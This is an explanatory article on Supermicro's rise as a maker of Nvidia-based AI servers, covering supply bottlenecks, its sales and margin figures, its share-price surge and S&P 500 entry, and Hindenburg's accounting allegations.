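# Supermicro's rise as a supplier of Nvidia-based AI servers, 2023–2024

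## What Supermicro makes and where it stood before the AI boom

Super Micro Computer, known as Supermicro, is a company in San Jose, California, that makes servers and data-storage machines. A server is a computer that sits in a data center and does work for other computers over a network. For three decades the company sold these machines to a wide range of business customers and was little known outside the industry. Between early 2023 and the end of 2024 it became one of the largest builders of servers for training AI models. Its sales doubled in fiscal 2024 (its financial year from July 2023 to June 2024), its shares joined the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed Supermicro racks in its Colossus cluster in Memphis. The growth has continued since, and Supermicro (2026) reported sales of $39.1 billion for fiscal 2026, more than five times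 those of fiscal 2023.

Training a large AI model takes thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, running together for weeks or months. The chips can't run until a server maker mounts them, supplies power and cooling, and connects them to one another. Faster delivery of working machines lets a developer start training sooner. The main dispute about Supermicro's rise is how much of it came from doing this work faster than rivals, and how much from having Nvidia's chips when other sellers were short of them.

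### From Nvidia's chip to the data center

Nvidia, based a few miles from Supermicro in Silicon Valley, sells most of the GPUs that AI companies use for training. It designs the chips and outsources the manufacturing to companies listed in its *2024 Annual Report* (2024). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung make the silicon wafers. Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung supply the memory. Contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, assemble and test the final products.

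The H100, the chip at the center of the 2023 boom, needs very fast memory right beside its processor. After making the wafer, TSMC mounts the processor and several stacks of memory on a shared slice of silicon, then fixes that slice to a base. This process, called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), turned out to be the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain.

The finished GPUs then go onto a board such as Nvidia's HGX H100, which carries eight GPUs and four switch chips. Nvidia describes every GPU as connected to all four switches, so any two GPUs can exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, more than 14 times the bandwidth of the standard connection inside servers of the previous generation. Training depends on this speed because the eight GPUs split the calculations for one model and have to keep swapping partial results.

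*NVIDIA DGX versus NVIDIA HGX What is the Difference*, an explainer from the server hardware review site ServeTheHome, describes how Nvidia came to sell the board ready-made. In the generation of the P100 chip, each server maker built its own board, bought loose GPUs from Nvidia and screwed them down. The work was delicate, and one large manufacturer in Texas allegedly cracked whole trays of GPUs by applying the heat-conducting paste too thickly. With the next chip, the V100, Nvidia standardized the board, added the switches and began installing the GPUs and their coolers itself. By the time of the H100, server makers could no longer buy loose chips of this kind to mount on their own boards.

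The change spared companies like Supermicro some of the hardest engineering in the machine and the risk of ruining very expensive parts. But it also gave every competitor the same starting point and let Nvidia charge a higher margin for the board than for loose chips. Nvidia also sells its own complete servers, called DGX, built around the same board.

The server maker handles everything around the GPUs. A GPU server needs ordinary processors to feed data to the GPUs, main memory, storage, network cards, power supplies, a metal chassis, and fans or liquid to remove heat. ServeTheHome notes that makers can vary nearly all of this, including the choice of Intel, AMD or Arm-based processors, the amount of memory, the network cards and the density of the layout. The GPU part stays fixed, and the server maker chooses the rest, makes it fit, assembles the machine and tests it under load.

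Many buyers want more than single servers. A rack-scale supplier delivers a whole rack, a cabinet of servers wired and cooled as one unit, already assembled and tested. In *Supermicro CEO*, an early 2024 interview with the trade magazine CRN, chief executive Charles Liang said the customer only has to connect a power cable and a network cable, plus a tube if the rack is liquid-cooled, and the machines are ready to run. He said an AI rack draws 40 or 80 kilowatts, or even more. Forty kilowatts is about what thirty American homes use on average, and all of it turns into heat inside the cabinet. Liquid cooling adds to the server maker's work because, as Supermicro's *Form 10-K* (2025) explains, somebody has to design the plates on the chips, the pipework and the pumping units together with the rack.

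The server maker has no say over the GPU's speed, price or release date, or over how many boards Nvidia ships. Supermicro's *Form 10-K* (2023), its annual report to the US securities regulator, states that the company had no long-term agreements obliging its suppliers, including Nvidia, to keep supplying it. The same report puts Supermicro's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of the goods, at a thin 18.0% for fiscal 2023. The other 82% went to materials, contract manufacturing, factory labor and shipping.

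### The building-block method

Supermicro attributes its speed to a design approach it calls "Server Building Block Solutions". The company designs circuit boards, chassis, power supplies and cooling parts that fit together in many combinations. When a chip company releases a new product, Supermicro's engineers design only the parts the new chip requires and reuse existing ones for the rest, working on several models at once.

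In March 2023 Supermicro unveiled workstations and rack systems built around Nvidia's H100 GPU. The rack systems came in six heights, from 1U to 8U, where a "U" is the standard unit of rack height, about 4.4 centimeters. A tall chassis leaves room for air to cool eight GPUs, while a flat one fits a few GPUs into little space. Customers could choose a system that suited their building and budget instead of adapting the building to a single model.

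Two other practices support the method. Supermicro's engineers work with Nvidia, Intel and AMD while a chip is still in development, so that server and chip can come out together. "Whatever Nvidia develops, we pretty much sync up with them," Liang told CRN. The company also keeps design and assembly close to each other. Of its 5,126 employees in June 2023, 2,448 worked in research and development, and it completed more than half of its servers and storage machines in San Jose. An engineer with a faulty prototype could walk over to the production line. But two outside firms with family ties to Liang, Ablecom and Compuware, helped design and make the chassis and power supplies.

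Shared parts also reduce the risk of unsold inventory. Supermicro has to buy parts before it knows exactly what customers will order, and a power supply that fits ten models is less likely to end up unsold than one that fits a single model.

It is harder to say how large an advantage this gave Supermicro. The account is the company's own, and most hardware companies boast of being first to market. The method is plausible, and the breadth of the H100 range in March 2023 is evidence for it. But the range is weaker evidence of whether Dell was two weeks or six months behind, and the commercial value of speed depends on that gap. Speed also brings risk, and Supermicro warned its investors that first-generation products are more likely to contain undiscovered flaws.

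### Between the big brands and the contract builders

Supermicro has two groups of competitors. The first consists of the large brands Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Cisco. They sell to companies and governments of every kind, and have big sales forces, support staff around the world, and many products besides servers. Supermicro concedes that most of its rivals have longer histories, better-known names and far more money.

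The other side consists of original design manufacturers, or ODMs, such as Foxconn (the trade name of Hon Hai), Quanta and Wiwynn, which design and build servers in very large numbers at very low cost, often for cloud companies that know exactly what they want. The division was already visible in 2018, when Nvidia released an earlier board called the HGX-2. According to TOP500's *NVIDIA Brings HPC and AI Under Single Platform with HGX-2* (2018), Supermicro, Lenovo, Wiwynn and QCT, Quanta's server brand, planned to sell servers with the board, while Foxconn, Inventec, Quanta and Wistron were designing systems for some of the world's largest cloud data centers. Some ODMs, including Foxconn and Wistron, also work earlier in the supply chain, assembling products for Nvidia itself.

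Supermicro sat somewhere between branded server makers such as Dell and original design manufacturers (ODMs). It sold a catalog of products under its own name, as Dell did, both through resellers and to more than a thousand direct customers a year. It also designed the inside of its machines, ran its own factories and would alter a design for a large order, as an ODM would. This suits buyers who want hundreds or thousands of GPUs soon, in a particular configuration, and have no hardware team to design the servers. A cloud giant with hundreds of hardware engineers has little need for such a supplier, and a bank that wants forty servers and a support contract in twelve countries will probably choose Dell. Few buyers fit Supermicro's position before 2023, but the AI boom produced a good number of them among AI start-ups and the smaller cloud companies that rent out GPUs.

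Supermicro described the barriers to entry in its market as "relatively low" and expected further pressure on prices. It also said that original design manufacturers (ODMs) were increasingly selling machines under their own brands, and that some of them had been its suppliers and might use what they had learned to compete with it.

### The company before 2023

Charles Liang, an engineer from Taiwan, founded Supermicro in 1993 with his wife, Sara Liu, and Wally Liaw. Nvidia was founded the same year, about ten miles away. Supermicro started with circuit boards for servers and later made complete servers. It went public in March 2007.

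Supermicro introduced its first family of GPU servers in June 2009, well before most of the industry thought of GPUs as AI hardware. Until then, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA and Supermicro Announce Server with Integrated Tesla Hardware* (2009), anyone who wanted GPUs in a server usually needed a very large machine or a separate box. Supermicro put Nvidia's Tesla hardware inside a 1U chassis, the thinnest standard size. In Supermicro's announcement (2009), Nvidia manager Andy Keane called the server "a uniform building block for large-scale GPU Computing deployments".

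Buyers in 2009 mostly wanted to run scientific and engineering calculations, so Liang's later statement that the company has focused on AI for 15 or 20 years overstates its history. Still, the early start gave Supermicro more than a decade of practice in powering and cooling Nvidia's chips in tight spaces, and a working relationship with Nvidia's engineers. By Liang's account, it began delivering complete racks around 2019, also before the AI boom.

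Supermicro had factories in three places. San Jose remained the largest, with about 1.3 million square feet of offices and production space that the company owned in mid-2023. Taoyuan, in Taiwan, had another 954,000 square feet, and a smaller site at Den Bosch in the Netherlands served Europe. Supermicro had also agreed to buy land in Malaysia for another plant. Although it had not built up this capacity in anticipation of ChatGPT, it already had buildings, trained staff and test equipment when orders surged.

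Supermicro's shares returned to the Nasdaq exchange only in January 2020, after late accounts and a restatement. But the business was growing fast before the AI boom, according to the company's figures.

| Fiscal year (to 30 June) | Sales | Gross margin | Net income | Complete systems as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $3.56 billion | 15.0% | $112 million | 78.4% |
| 2022 | $5.20 billion | 15.4% | $285 million | 85.9% |
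| 2023 | $7.12 billion | 18.0% | $640 million | 92.2% |

Supermicro's sales doubled between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2023. The larger yearly increase, 46%, came in fiscal 2022, which ended five months before ChatGPT's release. That year the company sold about 23% more computing units at prices about 32% higher. The cause shifted in fiscal 2023, when Supermicro attributed the increase mainly to large companies and data center operators buying GPU servers, other high-performance machines and whole racks.

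Supermicro still had a broad customer base, with no customer accounting for more than 10% of sales in any of the three years. That is striking for a supplier of AI hardware, and at least one customer later passed the 10% mark.

### The H100 shortage

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Once it became known that the service ran on Nvidia's eight-GPU boards, the boards became what ServeTheHome called "hot commodities". Early in 2023 Nvidia announced that their successor, the H100 system, was in full production, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that interest in generative AI was accelerating among start-ups and major enterprises. For the three months to 28 January 2024, Nvidia (2024) reported data center revenue of $18.4 billion, five times that of a year before.

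Supply could not match that pace. TSMC could make enough processors but could not package enough of them together with their memory. "It is not the shortage of AI chips," its chairman, Mark Liu, told the newspaper Nikkei in September 2023, according to Shilov (2023) in *TSMC*. The company was meeting only about 80% of its customers' needs for CoWoS, the packaging technology, and Liu expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half.

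Other packaging firms were slow to step in because the equipment is expensive and mistakes can be too. Shilov points out that a mistake on an ordinary processor destroys one chip, while a mistake on a large AI package destroys several chips and a set of memory stacks worth hundreds or thousands of dollars. TSMC did expand, but demand grew faster. TrendForce (2023), a market research firm, found that demand for Nvidia's A100 and H100 had already pushed CoWoS capacity up by nearly half since the start of the year, and TSMC's chief executive planned to double it again in 2024.

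In 2023 server makers competed for Nvidia's boards, and Nvidia decided who got them. Liang told CRN that Supermicro felt the shortage like everyone else: "Not enough supply, but very strong demand." But *Super Micro rides the AI wave to a Fortune 500 debut* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Supermicro managed to fill its servers with Nvidia chips while the industry went short, and that the long friendship between Liang and Huang seemed to help. Goldman gives no allocation figures, so the friendship's role remains a guess. Another possible explanation is that Nvidia had good reason to send boards to a company that could quickly turn them into working machines, because boards waiting in a warehouse for a chassis would not lead to new orders. A seller with H100 servers ready to ship in the spring of 2023 had customers who could not get them elsewhere and would lose months of training time by waiting.

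## How sales doubled in fiscal 2024, and Nvidia's part in it

In January–March 2023, the first full quarter after ChatGPT's release, Supermicro's sales fell to $1.28 billion from $1.80 billion the quarter before. They rose 70% the next quarter, and by April–June 2024 they were more than four times their January–March 2023 level. The table also gives operating cash flow, the cash the business brings in or uses up before investment and fundraising.

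| Quarter | Sales | Gross margin | Operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | $1.28 billion | 17.6% | $198 million |
| April–June 2023 | $2.18 billion | 17.0% | −$9 million |
| July–September 2023 | $2.12 billion | 16.7% | $270 million |
| October–December 2023 | $3.66 billion | 15.4% | −$595 million |
| January–March 2024 | $3.85 billion | 15.5% | −$1,520 million |
| April–June 2024 | $5.31 billion | 11.2% | −$635 million |

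Sales grew unevenly during the year. They slipped slightly in July–September 2023, then rose 73% in the next quarter, 5% in the one after and 38% in April–June 2024. This pattern fits a company whose sales depend on when boards arrive and when a few very large orders ship.

Supermicro's managers underestimated how much sales would grow. Until January 2024 they expected sales of $10 billion to $11 billion for the year to June. Supermicro (2024) then raised the range to $14.3–14.7 billion, an increase of $4 billion at the midpoint with half the year already over. In April Supermicro (2024) raised it again, to $14.7–15.1 billion.

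Supermicro's sales rose from $7.12 billion in fiscal 2023 to $14.99 billion in fiscal 2024, according to its audited accounts. The preliminary results that Supermicro (2024) published in August showed sales of $14.94 billion, but $50 million more gross profit than the audited accounts. If the whole correction belongs to the last quarter, that quarter's gross margin was about 10.2%, a percentage point lower than in the table. Supermicro (2025) did not file its annual report until February 2025, after a dispute over the accounts, and did not restate any previously filed financial statements.

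American customers accounted for most of the increase. Sales in the United States rose from $4.83 billion to $10.19 billion, which Supermicro attributes mainly to large companies and data center operators buying GPU servers and whole racks at higher average prices. Sales in Asia nearly tripled, to $2.91 billion.

### How much came from Nvidia

Supermicro discloses what share of its purchases comes from each of its largest suppliers, but identifies them by label instead of name. One supplier made up 65.4% of purchases in fiscal 2024, while the highest share for any supplier in fiscal 2023 was 30.7%. The 2024 supplier is almost certainly Nvidia, though this is inferred from the fact that nothing else in a GPU server costs nearly as much as the GPUs. Supermicro also warns in its filing that the same label may refer to different suppliers in different years, so the two percentages do not show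 that one supplier's share doubled.

The company that supplied 65.4% of Supermicro's purchases in fiscal 2024 can have supplied no more than 30.7% the year before. In fiscal 2024, Supermicro spent about $12.6 billion on components, materials and contract manufacturing for the goods it sold, and its inventory grew by another $3.0 billion. That makes total purchases of roughly $15.5 billion, of which the main supplier received about $10 billion. In fiscal 2023, Supermicro spent about $5.5 billion on parts, so the same supplier received at most about $1.7 billion. Purchases from this supplier therefore grew about sixfold, and possibly more, while Supermicro's total sales doubled.

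If the supplier was Nvidia, the $10 billion can also be used to estimate Supermicro's rough share of Nvidia's data center sales. It averages $2.5 billion a quarter, about one-seventh of Nvidia's $18.4 billion in data center revenue for the three months to January 2024, the middle of Supermicro's financial year. The estimate is crude because Nvidia's sales were rising fast and included networking equipment, and because some of the boards Supermicro had bought were still in its warehouses in June. It still suggests that Supermicro was a major outlet for Nvidia's chips but that most of them reached data centers by other routes.

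Outsiders could see how close Supermicro and Nvidia were from their joint engineering work and Supermicro's early H100 systems, though Supermicro also did joint engineering with other companies. Huang joined Liang on stage at Computex, the Taipei computer trade fair, in 2023 and 2024. These appearances are poor evidence of favored treatment, since Huang also appeared with Michael Dell at Dell's own conference in May 2024.

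Direct subsidies from suppliers were small. Supermicro's research and development costs rose by 51% in fiscal 2024, to $464 million, and much of that work went into matching its products to new processors. Suppliers and customers together contributed only about $22 million in fees toward those costs. If Nvidia favored Supermicro, it did so in its supply of boards, but neither company has published the allocations that would show whether this happened.

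### Chips, speed or price

Supermicro's doubled sales do not by themselves show that it beat its competitors, because strong demand would have raised sales for any seller of GPU servers. Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue grew fivefold over nearly the same period in which Supermicro's sales roughly doubled, although Supermicro's total includes ordinary servers, whose sales were growing far more slowly.

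Supermicro's lead over Dell in AI servers lasted about half a year. Dell told investors that it shipped about $0.8 billion of AI servers in the three months to January 2024 and had another $2.9 billion of orders, which it could not yet fill. Supermicro's sales in October–December 2023 were $1.86 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase more than twice the size of Dell's AI shipments. In May–July 2024 Dell shipped $3.1 billion of AI servers, and over the year to January 2025 it shipped nearly $10 billion.

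The ODMs that build for the cloud giants had a much bigger presence than either Supermicro or Dell. Even if all of Supermicro's sales in October–December 2023 and all of Dell's AI shipments in the quarter to January had gone to Nvidia, the total would have been less than a quarter of Nvidia's data center revenue. Most of the rest must have come through ODMs and other server makers. Supermicro did well among the buyers that were open to it, but it did not displace the ODMs.

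The effect of a good supply of chips is harder to separate from that of fast work, because both would produce an early lead. Supermicro's inventory figures weaken the case for speed, at least on the factory floor. Its inventory equalled about 73 days of the quarter's cost of sales at the end of June 2023, about 115 days in March 2024, and about 85 days at the end of June 2024. Part of the increase came from growth, because a company that expects a bigger quarter buys the parts beforehand. Still, goods were not passing through Supermicro any faster during the boom. The speed advantage that best fits the record is finishing designs early, so that boards could go into machines as soon as Nvidia shipped them.

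Low prices also contributed to the growth in sales. Supermicro's margin fell from 18.0% to 13.8% in fiscal 2024, which the company attributes to a strategy of "competitive pricing to gain market share", stronger competition, and a change in its products and customers. A shortage alone doesn't easily explain this, since a seller with goods that rivals can't get should be able to charge more. Supermicro kept little of any extra profit the shortage created, because Nvidia could raise its prices and large customers could bargain for lower ones.

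Some of the decline in gross margin may have come from passing on the cost of additional GPUs without a markup, rather than from cutting prices. Suppose a maker earns $18,000 of gross profit on a machine that sells for $100,000, a margin of 18%. If the next model contains another $80,000 of GPUs and the maker passes them on at cost, the machine sells for $180,000 and the same $18,000 is a margin of 10%. The published accounts don't separate this effect from deliberate discounts, and Supermicro's explanation is consistent with both.

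Liquid cooling came too late to explain most of the growth. In April 2024 Supermicro still listed a "fully production ready" liquid-cooled version among the new products about to reach volume, and by then quarterly sales had already tripled from a year earlier. Liquid cooling contributed more in the following quarter. According to a summary of the August 2024 conference call, *Super Micro Computer, Inc. Q4 FY2024 Earnings Call*, Supermicro paid extra to rush scarce liquid-cooling parts, and component shortages pushed about $800 million of sales into July. The company also blamed the weak profit on a larger share of shipments to very large data centers.

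Sales most likely doubled because demand was heavy and Supermicro had designs ready and a good supply of boards, then used low prices to win large orders as its rivals caught up. The supply of boards probably mattered most in the second half of 2023, when Dell had orders waiting to be filled. Price mattered more in the quarters after that. No one can calculate how much each contributed without Nvidia's allocation figures.

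### What the growth cost

In fiscal 2024 Supermicro's sales rose by $7,866 million and its gross profit by $778 million. Each added dollar of sales therefore brought in about 10 cents of gross profit, compared with an average of 18 cents the year before. Running costs such as engineering, sales staff and administration rose by $329 million, leaving less than 6 cents of additional operating profit per added dollar of sales.

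Gross margin fell further in the last quarter of the fiscal year. Sales rose by almost $1.5 billion between January–March and April–June 2024, but gross profit stayed at about $597 million in the preliminary results. The comparison is worse in the audited accounts, which include a $50 million correction.

Growth also used up cash. Supermicro earned net income of $1,153 million in fiscal 2024, but its operating cash flow was minus $2,486 million. The difference comes from timing. A server maker pays for GPUs, assembles and tests the rack, ships it, and then waits for the customer to pay. It records the profit on delivery, which may be weeks after it paid the supplier and weeks before the customer pays. As long as orders grow each month, the company is paying for a larger batch than the one it is collecting on.

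According to the preliminary balance sheet, inventory rose from $1,446 million to $4,408 million over the year, tying up $2,962 million in cash. Unpaid customer bills rose from $1,148 million to $2,668 million, tying up another $1,520 million. Supermicro offset part of this by owing its suppliers $768 million more than a year earlier. Together, the three changes absorbed about $3.7 billion, more than three times the year's profit. Smaller items account for the rest of the gap between profit and cash flow.

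Most of the money in a negative cash flow of this kind comes back when customers pay, so it is not a loss. But Supermicro had to raise cash in the meantime, which it did by selling shares and bonds and by borrowing from banks. Unsold GPUs also carry a risk that the profit figure does not show, because they lose value when Nvidia releases a better chip. Supermicro's inventory write-downs rose by $52 million in fiscal 2024 and by another $150 million in fiscal 2025.

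### Forecasts and results after June 2024

In August 2024 Supermicro forecast sales of $26 billion to $30 billion for fiscal 2025. Actual sales were $21.97 billion, about 15% below the bottom of the range. Sales in the first quarter, July–September 2024, were $5.9 billion, against a forecast of $6 billion to $7 billion. Sales for the full year were still 47% higher than in fiscal 2024, but almost all of that increase came from growth before the end of summer 2024. Quarterly sales did not keep growing during fiscal 2025, and in January–March 2025 they fell to about $4.6 billion.

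In November 2024, during this slack period, the Taiwanese trade press reported that Nvidia was moving orders from Supermicro to other server makers. Supermicro replied on its conference call that Nvidia had confirmed its allocation was unchanged. The sales figures are consistent with some lost orders, but equally consistent with customers waiting for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, or hesitating while the company's accounts were in dispute. A lasting loss of supply seems unlikely, because Supermicro sold $12.7 billion of equipment in October–December 2025 alone, and in late 2026 its managers said it was among the first to ship racks with Vera Rubin, a newer Nvidia platform.

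Supermicro's gross margin fell to 11.1% in fiscal 2025, and the gross profit on each added dollar of sales shrank further, to about 5 cents. But cash flow turned positive, at $1,660 million, as customers paid off old bills and inventory grew by much less than the year before. This supports the view that the cash drain of fiscal 2024 came mostly from the pace of growth.

Fiscal 2026 began badly. Supermicro (2025) reported sales of $5.0 billion for July–September 2025, less than a year earlier, and an operating cash outflow of $918 million. Sales rose to $12.7 billion the next quarter, but gross margin was 6.3%, according to Supermicro (2026), so gross profit rose only about 70%. For the full year, Supermicro reported sales of $39.06 billion and a gross margin of 10.8%. Its operating cash outflow was $6.8 billion, as $8.9 billion was tied up in additional inventory and $3.9 billion in additional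 unpaid customer bills.

Supermicro's sales in the latest quarter, July–September 2026, were by far its highest yet. secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, gives sales of $19.9 billion, a gross margin of 12.7% and an operating cash flow of minus $434 million. In August, Supermicro had forecast sales of $14.5 billion to $15.5 billion. Part of the excess came from installations delayed from earlier periods, which accounted for about $2.3 billion of sales, according to AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings*, a summary of the conference call.

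Supermicro now expects revenue of $72 billion to $82 billion for fiscal 2027. Its forecast for the current quarter also exceeded Wall Street's estimates, according to Reuters' *Super Micro forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI server demand* (2026). These forecasts warrant some caution because the company's forecasts were far too low in fiscal 2024 and far too high in fiscal 2025. On the earnings call, managers said that GPU shortages and customers' unfinished data centers limited deliveries more than demand did.

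Supermicro's margin still depends on what it sells. It reached 17.5% in April–June 2026, when AI equipment made up 59% of revenue, then fell as that share rose to 71%. Managers said that AI systems earn less per dollar of revenue than sales to ordinary businesses, and they expect a full-year margin of about 12%. Hsiao (2026), in *Supermicro's record AI server sales put margins and cash conversion in focus*, questions how much of the growth will turn into lasting profit and cash. Supermicro earned $1.6 billion in net income in the record quarter but used more cash than it brought in.

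## The share surge, the stock index entry and the accounting dispute

Supermicro's market value rose from about $4.5 billion at the end of 2022 to about $60 billion in early March 2024, then fell to about $18 billion by the end of 2024. On 30 September 2024 the company split each share into ten, which cut the share price to a tenth and left each holder's stake unchanged. The table gives closing prices with and without adjustment for the split.

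| Date | Before-split price | Split-adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2022 | $82.10 | $8.21 |
| 29 December 2023 | $284.26 | $28.43 |
| 1 March 2024 | $905.48 | $90.55 |
| 4 March 2024 | $1,074.34 | $107.43 |
| 13 March 2024 (highest close) | $1,188.07 | $118.81 |
| 31 December 2024 | $304.80 | $30.48 |

### Higher profit and a higher price for it

Supermicro's market value rose about thirteenfold between the end of 2022 and March 2024, from $4.5 billion to $60 billion, mostly because investors paid more for each dollar of its profit. The earlier value was about 7 times the $640 million Supermicro earned in fiscal 2023, which was then half over. The later value was about 52 times the $1,153 million it earned in fiscal 2024, which was then mostly over. Profit rose by a factor of 1.8 between the two fiscal years, while the multiple rose by a factor of 7.4. At the old multiple, the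 higher profit would have made Supermicro worth about $8 billion.

Most of the surge was therefore a bet on later growth. The bet was defensible, since $7 is a low price for a growing company and the sales forecast had just risen by $4 billion. Earnings did grow later. Supermicro earned $1.75 per share in July–September 2026 alone, according to secwatch.observer, compared with a preliminary $2.01 (split-adjusted) for all of fiscal 2024.

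The shares fell despite the company's growth. *Super Micro Falls 5% as Reported DOJ Smuggling Probe Weighs* (Moadel, 2026) gives a price of $25.46 (after the split) on 16 November 2026, 79% below the highest close of March 2024. If the company repeated its latest quarter for a year, that price would be less than $4 per dollar of profit, even lower than at the end of 2022. The price fell partly because the profit is now spread across more shares. There were about 910 million in the latest quarter, counting those that convertible debt could create, against 642 million (split-adjusted) in April–June 2024.

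### Joining the S&P 500

A committee at S&P Dow Jones Indices decides which companies belong to the S&P 500. In early 2024 a candidate needed a market value of at least $15.8 billion, according to Bloomberg News' *Super Micro, Deckers Outdoor to Join S&P 500 After Rebalancing* (2024). The company also had to meet standards for trading volume and for the share of its stock open to public investors, and it needed positive earnings both in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. No rule concerned a company's accounting history. Meeting the rules did not guarantee a place, because the committee chose among the eligible companies and considered the balance of industries in the index.

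Supermicro easily passed the profit test for the S&P 500, but its size had been the obstacle. Kiplinger's *Pricey Super Micro Computer Stock Pops on S&P 500 Inclusion* (2024) dates the decisive move in its market value past $15 billion to the middle of January 2024. After trading closed on Friday 1 March, S&P Dow Jones Indices announced that Supermicro would replace the appliance maker Whirlpool before trading opened on 18 March (*Super Micro Computer and Deckers Outdoor Set to Join S&P 500*, 2024). Whirlpool moved to the S&P MidCap 400, an index of medium-sized companies, which Supermicro was leaving.

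On Monday 4 March the shares closed 18.65% higher, which added roughly $9 billion to the company's value. The usual explanation is index funds. These funds hold every company in an index in proportion to its size, so they had to buy Supermicro whatever it cost, and other traders bought first in order to sell to them. Kiplinger notes that hundreds of funds had to do so, the largest with $500 billion in assets. (Funds that track the MidCap 400 had to sell, but far less money follows that index.)

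Forced buying by index funds can't fully explain the rise, though. Deckers Outdoor, the maker of Ugg boots, joined the index on the same day under the same rules, and index funds needed a broadly similar fraction of its shares, but its stock rose only 2.6%. Investors may have anticipated Deckers' entry earlier, since it had been large enough since October, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that enthusiasm for AI drove much of Supermicro's rise. Wall Street analysts' average price target for Supermicro was $795 (before the split), about 30% below the price that Monday.

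Supermicro's shares reached their highest close on 13 March 2024, three trading days before the company joined the S&P 500. On 22 July it also joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, replacing Walgreens Boots Alliance. It dropped out of the Nasdaq-100 in the annual review that December but stayed in the S&P 500. Funds that followed the Nasdaq-100 bought the shares in July and sold them in December, after the price had more than halved.

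### Raising money at the high price

The share price mattered to the business because fiscal 2024's growth used up about $2.5 billion of cash. Supermicro raised money three times within four months:

| Date | What it sold | Price or terms | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | About 2.4 million shares, a few of them from existing holders | $262 before the split ($26.20 after) | About $0.6 billion |
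| February 2024 | Convertible notes due in 2029 | No interest; convertible at about $1,341 before the split ($134 after) | $1.725 billion |
| March 2024 | 2 million shares | $875 before the split ($87.50 after) | $1.75 billion |

A convertible note is a loan that the lender may exchange for shares at a fixed price. Supermicro's lenders gave up interest for the chance to profit if the shares rose past $1,341, which they never did. Supermicro also bought capped calls, options that would offset part of the dilution if lenders converted. In August 2024, the company reported an after-tax interest charge on the notes of only $1.5 million for the fiscal year. It amended the notes in March 2025, according to its *2025 Form 10K*.

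In March 2024, after the surge in its share price, Supermicro raised $1.75 billion by selling shares equal to about 3% of its value. At its end-2022 valuation, it would have had to sell nearly 40% to raise the same amount. Financing of all kinds brought in $3.9 billion over the fiscal year, which covered the cash used by operations and investment and added $1.2 billion to the bank balance. Without this financing, Supermicro could hardly have bought boards as fast as it did, so the share price was partly a cause of the company's growth as well as a result of it.

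The company has kept raising money since, including $7 billion in June 2026 from shares and share-linked securities. Its bank debt and convertible notes totaled $8.6 billion in September 2026, up from $2.2 billion in June 2024.

### The 2018 delisting and the fall before Hindenburg

Supermicro's market value fell from about $60 billion in March 2024 to about $35 billion by late August, before anyone published a new allegation about its accounts. On 19 April the shares fell 23% after the company announced the date of its quarterly results without giving preliminary figures, though it had given them in January. They fell by a fifth on 7 August, the day after the company reported a gross margin of 11.2%. Disappointments like these accounted for more than half of the value Supermicro lost that year after early March.

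The accounting dispute drew renewed attention to an earlier case. Nasdaq suspended trading in Supermicro's shares in August 2018 because the company had not filed its accounts, and readmitted them in January 2020. In August 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, charged the company with "widespread accounting violations", mainly involving more than $200 million of improperly recorded revenue and understated expenses (The Free Press Journal, *Hindenburg's Latest Target Is Super Micro Computer, Labels Several Allegations*). Recording a sale too early raises the current quarter's revenue and lowers a later quarter's. Supermicro paid $17.5 million to settle. The SEC separately charged and fined Howard Hideshima, the former chief financial officer (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

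### Hindenburg's allegations and the company's replies

Hindenburg Research was a short seller, a firm that bets on a share price falling and then publishes its reasons. On 27 August 2024 it released *Super Micro*, based on a three-month investigation that drew on interviews with former senior employees and on court, company and customs records. The report alleged accounting manipulation, undisclosed dealings with related companies, and breaches of sanctions and export controls. Charles Liang replied in a letter to customers that it contained "false or inaccurate statements" and misleading presentations of public information. He wrote that Supermicro would answer "in due course" and reminded readers that a short seller gains when the price drops, though that incentive does not show whether the evidence was sound.

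Liang said he expected no material changes to the fiscal 2024 results. Customer payments provide an outside check, because nobody pays the bills for invented sales. Supermicro's customers paid down their bills in fiscal 2025, which is good evidence that most of the doubled sales were real. It is much weaker evidence about whether the company recorded some sales a few weeks early, the kind of problem the SEC had found before.

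The charge of "sibling self-dealing" concerned Ablecom and Compuware, the two Taiwanese firms that help make Supermicro's chassis and power supplies. Charles Liang's brother Steve runs Ablecom, and his brother Bill runs Compuware. In June 2025, Charles and his wife owned about 10.5% of Ablecom, and Steve and his family owned about 35%. Charles also borrowed $12.9 million from Steve's wife to repay loans secured on his stock, which lenders called in when the 2018 suspension drove down the shares. With interest, he owed $16.8 million by June 2025.

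Supermicro discloses these ties and concedes in the *2025 Form 10K* that it may not bargain with the two firms as hard as it would with strangers. Its purchases from them fell from 6.6% of the cost of sales in fiscal 2023 to 4.3% in fiscal 2024, but grew in dollar terms from about $385 million to about $555 million. If the fiscal 2024 prices were off by 10%, the error would be about $55 million before tax, or about 5% of that year's profit. That would matter to shareholders but could not explain a doubling of sales. These percentages cannot be used to assess Hindenburg's allegations of further dealings that Supermicro had not disclosed.

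Hindenburg also objected that Supermicro had taken back executives from the earlier scandal, starting less than three months after the SEC settlement, according to Quartz. Wally Liaw, the co-founder who left in 2018, returned as a consultant in May 2021, became a senior vice president and rejoined the board in December 2023. Prosecutors charged him in 2026 over the alleged smuggling of servers to China, and he has pleaded not guilty.

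### The late report and the auditor's resignation

The day after Hindenburg published its report, Supermicro announced that its annual report would be late. In a filing quoted in ABC News' *Super Micro Computer tumbles 25% on 10K reporting delay*, the company said managers needed "additional time" to assess its financial controls. The shares fell more that day than they had the day before, and Fortune (2024) put the market value at around $26 billion a week later. No one can say how much of the drop was due to Hindenburg's report and how much to the delay.

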